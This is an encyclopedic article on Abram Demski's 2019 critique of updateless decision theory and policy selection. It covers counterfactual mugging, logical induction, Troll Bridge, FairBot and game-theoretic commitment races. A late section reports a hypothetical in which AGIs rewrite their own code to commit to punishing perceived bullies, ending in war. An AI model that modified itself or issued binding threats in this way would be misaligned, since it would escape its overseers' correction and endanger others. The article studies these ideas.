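# Abram Demski's "Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection"

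## Updateless decision theory and policy selection before 2019

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, an agent should do what looks best from its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed or worked out anything, even after it has learned more. On 28 June 2019 Abram Demski, then working on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. He argued that UDT is wrong in spirit and not only in detail, because it has no good account of an agent that learns by thinking and no way to reason about games between multiple UDT agents.

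Before writing the post, Demski had tended to treat UDT as the ideal. In December 2017 he had also devised policy selection, the compromise named in the post's title. In his criticism, he assumes readers have some familiarity with both.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case for UDT is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced on 19 March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay expects to gain $450 (half of −$100 plus half of $1,000), while one that would refuse expects $0.

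Suppose the coin lands heads. An updateful agent, one that chooses by beliefs it has revised on everything learned so far, now knows that the tails branch never happened. The $100 buys nothing, so it refuses. Yet the same agent would gladly have bound itself to pay if someone had offered it the chance before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference entry on the subject, finds this inconsistency in both of the leading theories: causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, and evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the rest of the world. (The causal theorist accepts the early offer only if it comes before Omega scans the agent. Both verdicts also assume that the agent gives no weight to the thought that it might itself be Omega's simulation.)

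An updateless agent pays on heads without needing an earlier promise, because it still follows the plan that looked best from its prior. One can question whether this is rational, since the agent gives up real money for the sake of a branch it knows to be unreal. A defender of UDT can reply that the agent never wishes it could precommit.

### Three versions of the theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* put the reader in the position of a program that receives an input, comprising all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. The program considers what would happen in every world it cares about if it returned a given output on that input, including worlds that the input rules out. Demski calls this version UDT 1.0 and states it as follows: on seeing observation o, take the action a that maximises the expected utility of "my code outputs a on seeing o", with the expectation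 taken over the prior. The observation is part of the hypothesis being evaluated, but the agent does not update the prior on it.

In February 2010 Dai reported a bug in UDT 1.0. Omega copies an agent that runs it and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating with the other. If their choices differ, each gets $10; otherwise neither gets anything. Copy 1 considers what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth $0. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

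UDT 1.1 repairs this by choosing a policy, a rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe. With two inputs and two actions there are four policies. Two of them send both copies to the same letter and earn nothing. The other two split the copies and earn $10 each. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, say in favour of "A on 1, B on 2", and each then looks up its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. For each policy p the agent computes

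EU(p) = Σ M(p, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the worlds that the agent cares about, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(p, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements p. None of this depends on the input, so the agent can do the sum once and afterwards merely consult the winning policy.

UDT 1.0 can fail even when there is no symmetry to break. In an example from the LessWrong entry, an agent sees the result of a coin flip and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.1 always takes the $20, but UDT 1.0 can settle on $10 if its prior implies that its counterpart would.

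UDT 2, which Dai had sketched on a mailing list, makes two further changes. Its policies are programs instead of tables of inputs and outputs, and the agent decides as it goes how long to think about which one is best. Dai imagined a reasoning module that runs continuously and occasionally evaluates which program it would be best to become. One option is always to keep thinking and repeat the evaluation later. He conceded that he did not know how to make this precise.

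For problems without mathematical uncertainty, UDT has a tidy model. In 2014 cousin_it, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, described it as a game tree with one player. Chance nodes carry probabilities, decision nodes belong to the player, and the leaves carry utilities. Nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an "information set", and the player must behave the same way at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, the tree has one decision node for the real agent on heads and another for Omega's simulation on tails, both in the same information set. If the player pays with probability q, its expected utility is ½(−100q) + ½(1,000q) = 450q, so it should set q to 1. The model also gives the right answer to Dai's problem of the two copies, provided the copies count as one player at different nodes.

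The tree model could not settle two problems. One was counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, where a mathematical fact replaces the toss and the player could find out the result by a long calculation. cousin_it thought that paying was probably right but that the model lacked the detail to show it. The other was Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an agent can compute exactly what a weaker predictor has predicted about it. The tree cannot represent this problem at all, because the problem is essentially about uncertainty over calculations.

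### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent an agent that is unsure whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. The answer follows from what the agent already knows, so a perfectly coherent reasoner gives it probability 1 or 0 from the start, but a real reasoner has to compute it first. Logical uncertainty means not yet knowing what follows from the facts one has. Dai left it as an open problem in 2009 and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow supply the needed probabilities. That subroutine is M in McAllister's formula, and it is the only hard part of the formula.

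The gap is worse for UDT than for rival theories. An agent that calculates for an hour and then acts on the result has learned something and changed its beliefs, which is what UDT rules out for observations. A consistent updateless agent would need to be logically updateless, meaning it would keep judging policies by its original prior rather than one revised by its own calculations. But a prior formed before any calculation is a very poor basis for judging anything.

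The best theory of logical uncertainty available to Demski was logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. Very roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite sum can make unbounded profits from it. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper, shows how to build one. For any single trader there are prices at which that trader would make no trades, so the algorithm merges more and more traders into one "supertrader"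 and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader makes no trades. These prices often settle near the right value well before a proof is found. But the guarantees concern the long run, and prices in the first few days may be absurd.

MIRI wanted these tools for a theory of good decisions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that people who hope to build machines more capable than themselves should first be able to state what a good decision is, even if only through a procedure that would take too much computation ever to run. They thought this could not be left to the machine. An agent that starts with causal decision theory will rewrite itself to do better in some future dilemmas, but it will not change how it behaves towards anyone who already had a copy of its original code. (They use "policy selection" for the general idea behind UDT 1.1. Demski's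 later method is narrower.) Logical inductors looked like the missing part of such a theory, but Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* described two problems with using them. The first is that an agent never sees the results of actions it does not take. If the agent can take either $5 or $10, a trader who holds most of the market's wealth can bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The agent then takes the $5, the bet is void, and the trader keeps its money for next time. The second problem is that logical inductors are not updateless about computations. A Bayesian can go back to a prior and pick a policy from there, but a logical inductor has no earlier distribution over the possible results of computations, only an earlier and less informed set of prices.

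### How policy selection works

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes to use the ignorant prices anyway. Let n be the number of steps for which the agent can afford to run its inductor before it must act, and let Pₙ be the resulting market prices. The agent first stops much earlier, after m = f(n) steps, where f grows slowly. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n), so an agent with a million steps at its disposal would, using logarithms to base 2, stop after about twenty. At that point it considers a stock of policies, each of which is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ as input and returns an action. It picks the one with the highest expected utility by the early prices:

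best(n) = the policy p that maximises Eₘ[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ].

Then it runs the inductor for the full n steps, feeds Pₙ to the chosen policy, and does what comes out.

The formula uses x because n may be so large that the early market does not yet trade in sentences that mention it. The agent therefore asks about an unspecified problem x whose policy would be chosen at the same early stage. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, on a pseudorandom schedule that the early market cannot predict. This exploration deals with the $5 and $10 problem, since the agent sometimes takes the $10 and the pessimistic trader loses its money. The number of policies also has to grow with n, but not too fast. An agent that picks the best-looking of many badly estimated options will tend to pick one it has overestimated. If the number grows slowly enough, traders can profit by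 betting against the best-looking policies, which corrects the estimates. Demski did not work out a suitable growth rate but thought one probably exists.

One of the available policies is "take whichever action has the highest expected utility according to Pₙ". An agent that selects this policy early on has chosen to be updateful, which is sensible in most situations. The agent would instead select a policy that ignores later knowledge, or reacts to it in some unusual way, only where that knowledge would do harm.

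The method works best on Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor can run the inductor for only g(n) steps, fewer than the agent's n. An updateful agent reproduces the predictor's calculation, sees whether the closed box is full, and takes both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is there either way. Over a long series of such problems, the weaker predictor still learns what agents like this do, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

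If the agent instead chooses its policy after f(n) steps, with f(n) far smaller than g(n), it has not yet worked out what the predictor will do, but the predictor has time to rerun the agent's short calculation. The early prices therefore associate a policy of taking one box with a full box, and the agent selects that policy. Later the agent learns that the box is full and still leaves the $1,000. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better with a policy that takes one box just over 95% of the time, for an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the best policy is always to take one box.

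Policy selection handles the logical coin in the same way. Let heads mean that some distant digit of pi is even. After f(n) steps the market assigns this a probability of about one half, so the policy of paying on heads has an expected value of $450, and the agent adopts it. After n steps the agent knows the digit, and it pays if the digit is even. This works as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute. However, *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a note from February 2018, observes that in Agent Simulates Predictor the gain goes to the agent that decides, whereas in counterfactual mugging it goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. A person could want the first result but not the second.

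### The choice of f

Demski did not oversell any of this. He called policy selection ["just a dirty trick"](Demski) 

that offers no insight, and one that in practice depends on a careful choice of f. The agent must stop after its beliefs have become reasonably sensible but before it learns whatever it would be better off not acting on. If f grows too fast, the early market will already know the digit of pi and the agent will refuse to pay. A slower f brings more coins within reach, but then the agent commits itself on the strength of worse beliefs and takes longer to arrive at good policies. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off. What bothered him was that the method gives no guidance on where to settle.

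Sometimes no setting works. In one of his examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent finds this a chore but prefers it to never existing. It will adopt a flower-planting policy if it chooses before it knows whether it exists. If its starting axioms already describe it, or it begins with sense data, it never has the chance to choose that early.

Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to treat them. Demski answered that the opening prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Years later Richard Ngo suggested adding more layers, in which a very early market determines how the agent uses an early one, and so on. Martín Soto, who had by then worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that extra layers don't solve the problem. He argued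 that a market can still contain too little information if it is too early or too much if it is too late, and that nobody can say in general which information it should contain without already having that information. Soto seems right that there is no general rule, but some choices of f may still do well in the situations an agent is likely to meet.

A decision theory "tiles" if an agent that follows it does not want to replace itself with an agent that decides differently. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that some tiling result is probably provable, since a policy that would do better by acting like another equally fast policy can use the market to predict what the other would do and copy it. But the agent fixes its policy after f(n) steps. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still not want to replace itself, and he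 did not expect this approach to produce one.

### Troll Bridge

The method fails on one problem whatever f is. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 5. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses because of its random exploration. The agent should therefore cross whenever it is not exploring. But an agent that initially expects crossing to be worse than staying put will never learn this, because it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge then always blows up.

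Demski, who credited the ideas mainly to a colleague named Sam, argued that an agent with good initial beliefs reaches the same outcome. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here, S is the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that the early market has a proof of the statement, and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
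2. By the early prices crossing is then worth 0 and staying is worth 5, so the best policy is to stay. The agent can only be crossing because it is exploring.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, as the statement says.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it obtains a proof of the statement itself.

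From then on it avoids the bridge except when exploring. A slower-growing f only delays this, since any f that keeps growing will eventually reach the proof.

This proof is a sketch, and Demski said he had not checked it in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments and proposed testing it by giving 90% of the market's initial wealth to a trader that favours crossing. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, the trader is ruined at once and the argument holds. He allowed that the proof might fail if prices only move quickly towards 100%. The defeat is therefore likely but not established for every kind of inductor. It also has little to do with being updateless, because the agent's mistake is about what would happen if it acted otherwise, which is a worse form of Garrabrant's problem of untaken actions.

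### More than one agent

Christiano also asked what policy selection gets right that UDT 2 gets wrong, and Demski could not think of anything. The advantages he claimed for policy selection were that it can be defined precisely and that it is "mostly updateless", with f determining how updateless it is.

He was much more tentative about games. For two policy-selecting agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, he guessed at a policy he called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above the probability that Pₙ gives to the other's cooperation. Two such players would push each other towards full cooperation. But he pointed out that this is not an equilibrium, because a player who faces NicerBot gains by cooperating a little less than NicerBot does. He expected the situation to change a good deal if the two agents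 had different functions f, and so chose their policies at different stages. He left the game theory of such agents open, but said he was curious about it.

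## Demski's argument in the 2019 post

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski suspected that UDT's problems with games and with logical uncertainty were closely related. When he proposed policy selection eighteen months earlier, he had treated games as an unresolved detail.

### Thinking as a form of updating

Thinking is a kind of updating, so a strictly updateless agent has to choose its policy early. Demski points out that *Logical Induction* guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of beliefs at that stage.

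One possible solution is for the agent to adopt a policy of thinking longer before it chooses. But it will do this only if its early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how bad they are. An agent that is confidently wrong after twenty steps sees no reason to wait. Waiting also has a drawback, since an agent that waits until it knows the digit of pi in a counterfactual mugging will refuse to pay.

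Ideally, the agent's early beliefs would already allow for everything it might later work out, so that a policy chosen using them would respond sensibly to each result. Such beliefs are sometimes called a "thin prior". Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* lists three requirements for one. As the agent computes the prior more precisely, the prior must not lower the probability of worlds because they conflict with newly calculated facts. It must still give reasonable estimates of what each policy would lead to, and it must let the agent use later calculations.

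A logical inductor fails the first of these conditions. Its prices absorb each new result, and once it has computed a distant binary digit of pi there is no reasonable way to recover what it would have believed if the digit had come out differently. Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. While it is ignorant, the agent weighs gains in a world where the digit is 0 against losses in a world where it is 1. Once it knows the digit, it gives no weight to one of those worlds. The earlier agent and the later one have different goals, so the earlier one has a reason to tie the later one's hands. (Facts that are in the prior from the start do no such harm. The agent won't pay in a mugging that depends on them, but its goals don't shift either.)

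Demski wrote that nobody had found anything like a thin prior. That doesn't show that none exists, and one commenter on Benson-Tilsen's problem thought there ought to be a solution if the prior only had to be "not actively bad". This part of Demski's case is therefore an objection to UDT as it stood, with an essential component missing.

### Playing without looking

*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses a one-player game tree, which can represent several players if they want the same thing and so count as one. Demski was concerned with players who want different things.

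In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's listed first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An updateful driver works out what the other will do and makes the best response. It swerves if the other goes straight, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0, and goes straight if the other swerves, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3.

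Suppose this driver meets an updateless one, and each can tell what strategy the other has adopted, as game theorists usually assume. The updateless driver compares whole policies. If its policy is to swerve, the best-responder goes straight and the updateless driver gets 1. If its policy is always to go straight, the best-responder swerves and the updateless driver gets 4, so it goes straight. It could instead adopt the milder policy of swerving only if the other driver swerves. The best-responder would then get 0 for going straight and 3 for swerving, so both would swerve. Demski argues that an updateless agent can bully others or refuse to give in to bullies, and that an updateful agent has to adapt either way. In his terms, the updateless agent decides "before" the other in logical time, an informal ordering in which a computation comes later than those it takes into account.

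Two updateless drivers can't both decide before each other. Demski gives no figures for this case, but we can work out an example from the payoffs in the table. Suppose each driver's prior assigns probability q to the other having committed to going straight, and 1 − q to the other being a best-responder. Swerving is worth 1, because both kinds of opponent go straight against a driver who swerves. Going straight is worth 4(1 − q), which is more than 1 whenever q is below ¾. So if q is ½ for both drivers, each commits to going straight because it expects to get 2, and they both get 0.

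Better beliefs about the other driver would prevent the crash, but each driver would have to learn something before choosing in order to form them. Demski compares this to people writing their decisions on slips of paper at the same moment, with "no peeking!". Updateful agents often have to choose simultaneously too, but they can draw on experience of how such players behave.

Exact copies avoid crashing, because each can reason that the other will do whatever it does, and each gets 3 if both swerve but 0 if they crash. Some people had hoped that similar reasoning would work between updateless agents that were not copies. By 2019, Demski thought it would not, at least without new ideas that would probably look quite unlike UDT.

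### How players reach an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver picks at random with equal odds, giving each an expected utility of 2. The players cannot tell from the definition which equilibrium they are in. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, which Demski considers the main difficulty with putting updateless agents together.

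In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. In fictitious play, each player keeps a tally of the other's past moves and makes the best response to the average. With the payoffs above, a driver goes straight if it thinks the other swerves more than half the time. If one driver starts by expecting a swerve and the other expects the opposite, the first goes straight, the second swerves, and every round confirms what both believed. If both start with the same expectation, their moves match in every round, and they end up crashing in about half the rounds and swerving in the rest, for an average payoff of 1.5 each. Demski adds that this kind of repeated play often leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. A shared signal doesn't help in the Prisoner's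 Dilemma, because defecting is the better response whatever the signal is.

Demski, citing the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and colleagues, also notes that it is odd to learn a one-off game by playing it many times. If the game really repeats, a driver might crash on purpose for a while to teach the other to swerve. When a reader asked whether players could learn from past rounds without being able to consult them when choosing a move, Demski replied that the learning method could still do the teaching, by checking whether going straight makes the other player learn to swerve. He saw no principled way to allow the learning but forbid the teaching.

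In 2018 Demski had made the broader claim that in logical time every game is an iterated game. A chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in thought, and sees that the move loses. The real move comes logically later than that imaginary game, and the player has learned from it. An agent that wants to predict another can likewise treat simpler versions of their encounter, such as the same game with less time for both players to think, as earlier rounds. Two agents could then cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each doing what the other did in the "round" before. Demski warned readers not to take logical time too seriously, and one reader asked when two agents would have any incentive to use compatible versions of it.

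Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any achievable average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In Chicken, that minimum is 1. Two drivers could therefore be stuck in a pattern where they crash 65% of the time and both swerve 35% of the time. Each averages only 1.05, but neither departs from the pattern because the other would then go straight forever.

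Demski said that this turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, so each may settle for a hare. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. Demski reported that bad equilibria were hard to avoid in any decision algorithm he and his colleagues knew how to write down, and he concluded that reaching a good one takes learning. He thought it might be enough for the agent to learn from its own calculations, and he still considered it wiser not to update on ordinary observations.

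cousin_it objected in the comments that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because the best choice depends on which other players exist. Another commenter put this as a small argument: if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, no single strategy is best against all of them. So it is hardly a fault in UDT that it fails to provide one.

Demski answered that he wanted a satisfying way to think about games, not a winning strategy. His standard was decision theory for an agent acting alone in an uncertain world. No strategy is best for that agent in every possible world, but it can still use decision theory to work out what is best given its uncertainty. He thought Nash equilibrium fell short of this standard because it assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in. He also wanted game theory to be an application of decision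 theory, with no special kind of reasoning about other agents.

cousin_it replied that game theory has no special kind of reasoning. It applies even to side-blotched lizards, whose three mating variants may not reason at all. When players do reason, they still can't reason their way out of a bad situation unilaterally, so cousin_it saw game theory as an upper bound on all possible decision theories.

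cousin_it is right about the limit, and one should distrust any decision theory that promises good results against all comers. But the limit doesn't settle what an agent should believe about the other players, which was Demski's question. He was less sure of his ground on cooperation, and he allowed that perhaps agents simply shouldn't expect it. cousin_it also asked for a crisp toy problem to go with each of his points. That was a fair request, since the post mentions Chicken only in passing and never works through a case in which two updateless agents fail.

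### FairBot as a repeated game

When two updateless agents meet, they are supposed to find a cooperative outcome if there is one. Demski calls this a "handshake" and takes his toy model of it from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

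Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, although mutual defection would apparently also be consistent. FairBot's definition implies that if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then it does. Löb's theorem, which the Troll Bridge argument also uses, then implies that such a proof exists. The two programs need not be identical or written in the same language. Barasz and colleagues also show that nobody can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, as long as its proof system proves only truths.

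Demski reads FairBot as a player in a repeated game. Patrick LaVictoire's guide to Löb's theorem, the subject of MIRI's *New report* (2015), gives a procedure for working out what programs like FairBot do. The procedure runs in rounds, and in each round "x is provable" counts as true if x was true in every earlier round. Demski paraphrases this as "x has held up so far". The table shows FairBot's rounds against a copy of itself and against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

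| Round | FairBot and FairBot | FairBot and DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are no earlier rounds, so each counts the other's cooperation as provable. Both cooperate. | FairBot cooperates for the same reason. DefectBot defects. |
| 2 | Cooperation has held up so far. Both cooperate. | DefectBot's cooperation has failed once. Both defect. |
| 3 onwards | Both cooperate. | Both defect. |

This is the Grim Trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. Here, though, only the moves the programs finally settle on are real, and the earlier rounds are steps in a calculation. FairBot therefore loses nothing by cooperating in round 1, whereas someone playing Grim Trigger in a real repeated game would lose out in that round if the other player defected.

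Demski concludes that even agents that work purely by logic can be seen as simple learners, writing that "UDT can't dance with its eyes closed". The analogy supports him further if FairBot's rule is reversed, giving a program that defects if and only if it can prove that its opponent defects. Two of these programs defect in round 1, because defection counts as provable when there are no earlier rounds, and they defect in every later round. Löb's theorem applies to them just as it does to FairBot. The FairBots reach the good equilibrium because their programmers gave them a rule that starts them off cooperating, and neither program had to work out which equilibrium it was in.

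Demski wasn't confident that the analogy was good. He had wanted to treat an agent's uncertain expectations as a statistical summary of similar situations in the logical past, but it frustrated him that the agent's strategy would then depend on the summary and not on what happened in particular rounds. He called the argument "far from a proof of anything" and said he was just conveying intuitions, and the post contains no theorems.

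### The contest to be most "meta"

An updateless agent doesn't want to look at information until it has decided how best to use it. In a game, it would rather understand how the other players' policies come about, and choose its own policy to shape them, than take those policies as given and respond to them. Demski first says that such an agent wants to move first in every game. He then corrects this to say that it wants to be able to move first, since an early decision can always be a decision to wait.

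If two such agents meet, each tries to decide how to decide before the other does and without updating on what the other is like. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Demski sees two conflicting pressures as agents move up a level. One is that their choices become more complicated. Chicken has only two actions, but there are four policies for responding to the other driver's action, sixteen for responding to the other's choice among those four, and 65,536 for responding to the other's choice among those sixteen. The other is that each agent has to choose faster and in a simpler, more predictable way, so that the other agent can take its choice into account. Two people who try to choose policies early are thus in much the same position as two who try to choose actions late, except that they have more options and less time. Demski allows that this contest is only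 one picture of what UDT is meant to be and that a more useful one might exist. People later disputed whether updateless agents would really race to commit themselves.

Wei Dai agreed with this part of the post and with its account of the two areas UDT hadn't reached, and said he was still digesting the rest. He drew a different lesson from it, that any decision theory might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, perhaps in how quickly or cleverly it makes commitments. He thought it would be better to spend superhuman amounts of computation on finding such flaws than on running any particular theory.

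Another commenter doubted that opponents could exploit an agent for thinking more. This commenter argued that in Chicken, UDT should swerve against a driver who is simply mad but crash into a clever driver who has gone mad on purpose, because clever drivers would then have no reason to go mad. The commenter wrote down a version of UDT that looks for proofs about what each of its actions would achieve. Someone replied by asking whether a human would swerve against this program if it had far more computing power and could simulate the human's decision. The questioner would go straight, because the program would foresee this and swerve. The commenter eventually agreed about the result, so the player with less computing power wins here. To avoid this, the program would have to prove that the human goes straight and then not treat that as a fixed fact when choosing. This is logical updatelessness,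 which nobody knew how to achieve in general.

### Different veils

Some moral theories ask people to choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they will occupy. UDT applies a similar idea to one agent. The agent that pays in a counterfactual mugging acts as if it did not yet know how the coin had landed, and so coordinates with the self it would have been had the coin landed the other way. Demski also offers his argument as a criticism of veil-of-ignorance morality, because neither approach explains how several people could get behind the same veil.

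The difficulty is the common prior assumption, the assumption that agents start from the same probabilities and differ only because they receive different information. This is very reasonable for the possible selves of a single agent. But suppose two people consider a rule by which whoever turns out rich gives up 100 units of welfare so that whoever turns out poor gains 300. The first thinks either position equally likely and values the rule at +100. The second is 90% sure of being rich and values it at −60. They disagree even though both are reasoning impartially from behind a veil of ignorance.

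Demski argues that people share many beliefs in practice because they have long dealt with much the same reality and learned a lot about it. A veil of ignorance removes what they have learned, and with it the reason to expect their priors to match. An agent behind its own veil also can't find out which veil the others have chosen. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the same difficulty for updateless agents in general, who may adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate if their beliefs differ.

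This left Demski in what he called "an awkward position". He still thought that UDT got a lot right and that agents should be updateless about ordinary facts such as a coin toss, but being updateless about mathematics no longer made sense to him. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he suspected that there is no clean division between them.

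## Whether updateless agents would race to commit

Two months after Demski's post, Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, gave a name to the contest between updateless agents that Demski had described. In such a race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have done, but all of them may suffer as a result. Kokotajlo credited Demski, Wei Dai and Scott Garrabrant with having already described the updateless case.

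### How a race would start

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", a word he uses narrowly for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone created its present options by behaving badly. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat, because by then yielding is the better option. When two of them meet, the one that commits first in logical time, rather than clock time, dictates to the other.

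On this view, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so a consequentialist has a strong incentive to do it early. But it also has to decide how long to think about game theory before it commits, and it is under pressure to stop soon when others can predict its thinking.

The payoffs given earlier for Chicken illustrate the danger, though the example is not Kokotajlo's. Let p be the prior probability a driver assigns to the other driver yielding. A driver that commits at once to going straight gets 4 if the other yields and 0 if not, so it expects 4p. Suppose that a driver that waits will end up swerving, because the other will know it can be pressured into yielding. It then gets 3 if the other swerves too and 1 if the other goes straight, so it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Committing has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above one half. If both drivers put p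 at 0.6, each expects 2.4 from committing and 2.2 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

Whether agents would race to commit depends heavily on the assumption about waiting. A driver that could secretly learn the other's choice would go straight if the other swerved and swerve otherwise. Its expected payoff would be 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is never worse than 4p. So nobody has a reason to hurry unless the other players can tell, or guess, who looks before choosing.

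One of Kokotajlo's readers made the related objection that throwing out the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver doesn't see it. A driver can therefore protect itself with a blindfold, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that each driver still has to guess whether the other is wearing one, and two drivers who guess wrong can crash.

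Demski's own example of a disaster starts from good intentions. Two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) think for a while about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they go to all-out war.

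The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both standard mathematical accounts of a reasonable deal. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got from any deal. The two can differ if, for example, A and B are dividing a pie, A's utility is its share s, and B's is the square root of its share, √(1 − s), so that each further slice matters less to B. Nash's solution maximises s√(1 − s), which gives A two thirds. Kalai and Smorodinsky's sets s equal to √(1 − s), which gives A about 61.8%. If A uses Nash's solution and B uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's, A claims 66.7% and B claims 38.2%. Together they claim about 5% more than the whole pie, and each side regards the other as the bully.

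One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the incentive to commit early makes them choose while they are less wise than they could have been. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits from committing sooner. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answered that an AGI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A third is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and so be harmless. He had less of an answer to this one, saying he hoped it was true but did not want to count on it. He was also not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

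### Soto's trade-off

In February 2024 Martín Soto, drawing on his work with Demski, argued that no general method could give an agent both the benefits of learning and the advantages of updatelessness. For example, an agent that knows the digit of pi will refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging, and a driver in a game of Chicken who responds to the other's move invites bullying. This can happen even if the driver doesn't watch the other, because thinking about the game's basic incentives can reveal what the other is likely to do.

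Soto argued that an agent that tries to avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use will face it again when making that decision. If the decision procedure depends on everything the agent has learned, other agents can exploit that dependence as before. If it depends on none of it, the agent is being updateless about which information to use and has to choose based on its prior.

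In an easy case, an agent knows it will need the digit only to answer a quiz question, so it can commit to computing the digit for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. But agents rarely know in advance where a piece of information will help them and where it will hurt. In the framework that Soto and Demski built with logical inductors, what to update on remained a free parameter, much like the choice of f in policy selection.

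### The case for coordination

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said this picture of an agent afraid to learn did not match his understanding of updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so learning something cannot put it in conflict with its past or counterfactual selves. It should never need to stay ignorant, unless another agent is perverse enough to punish it for knowing something even when doing so harms the punisher.

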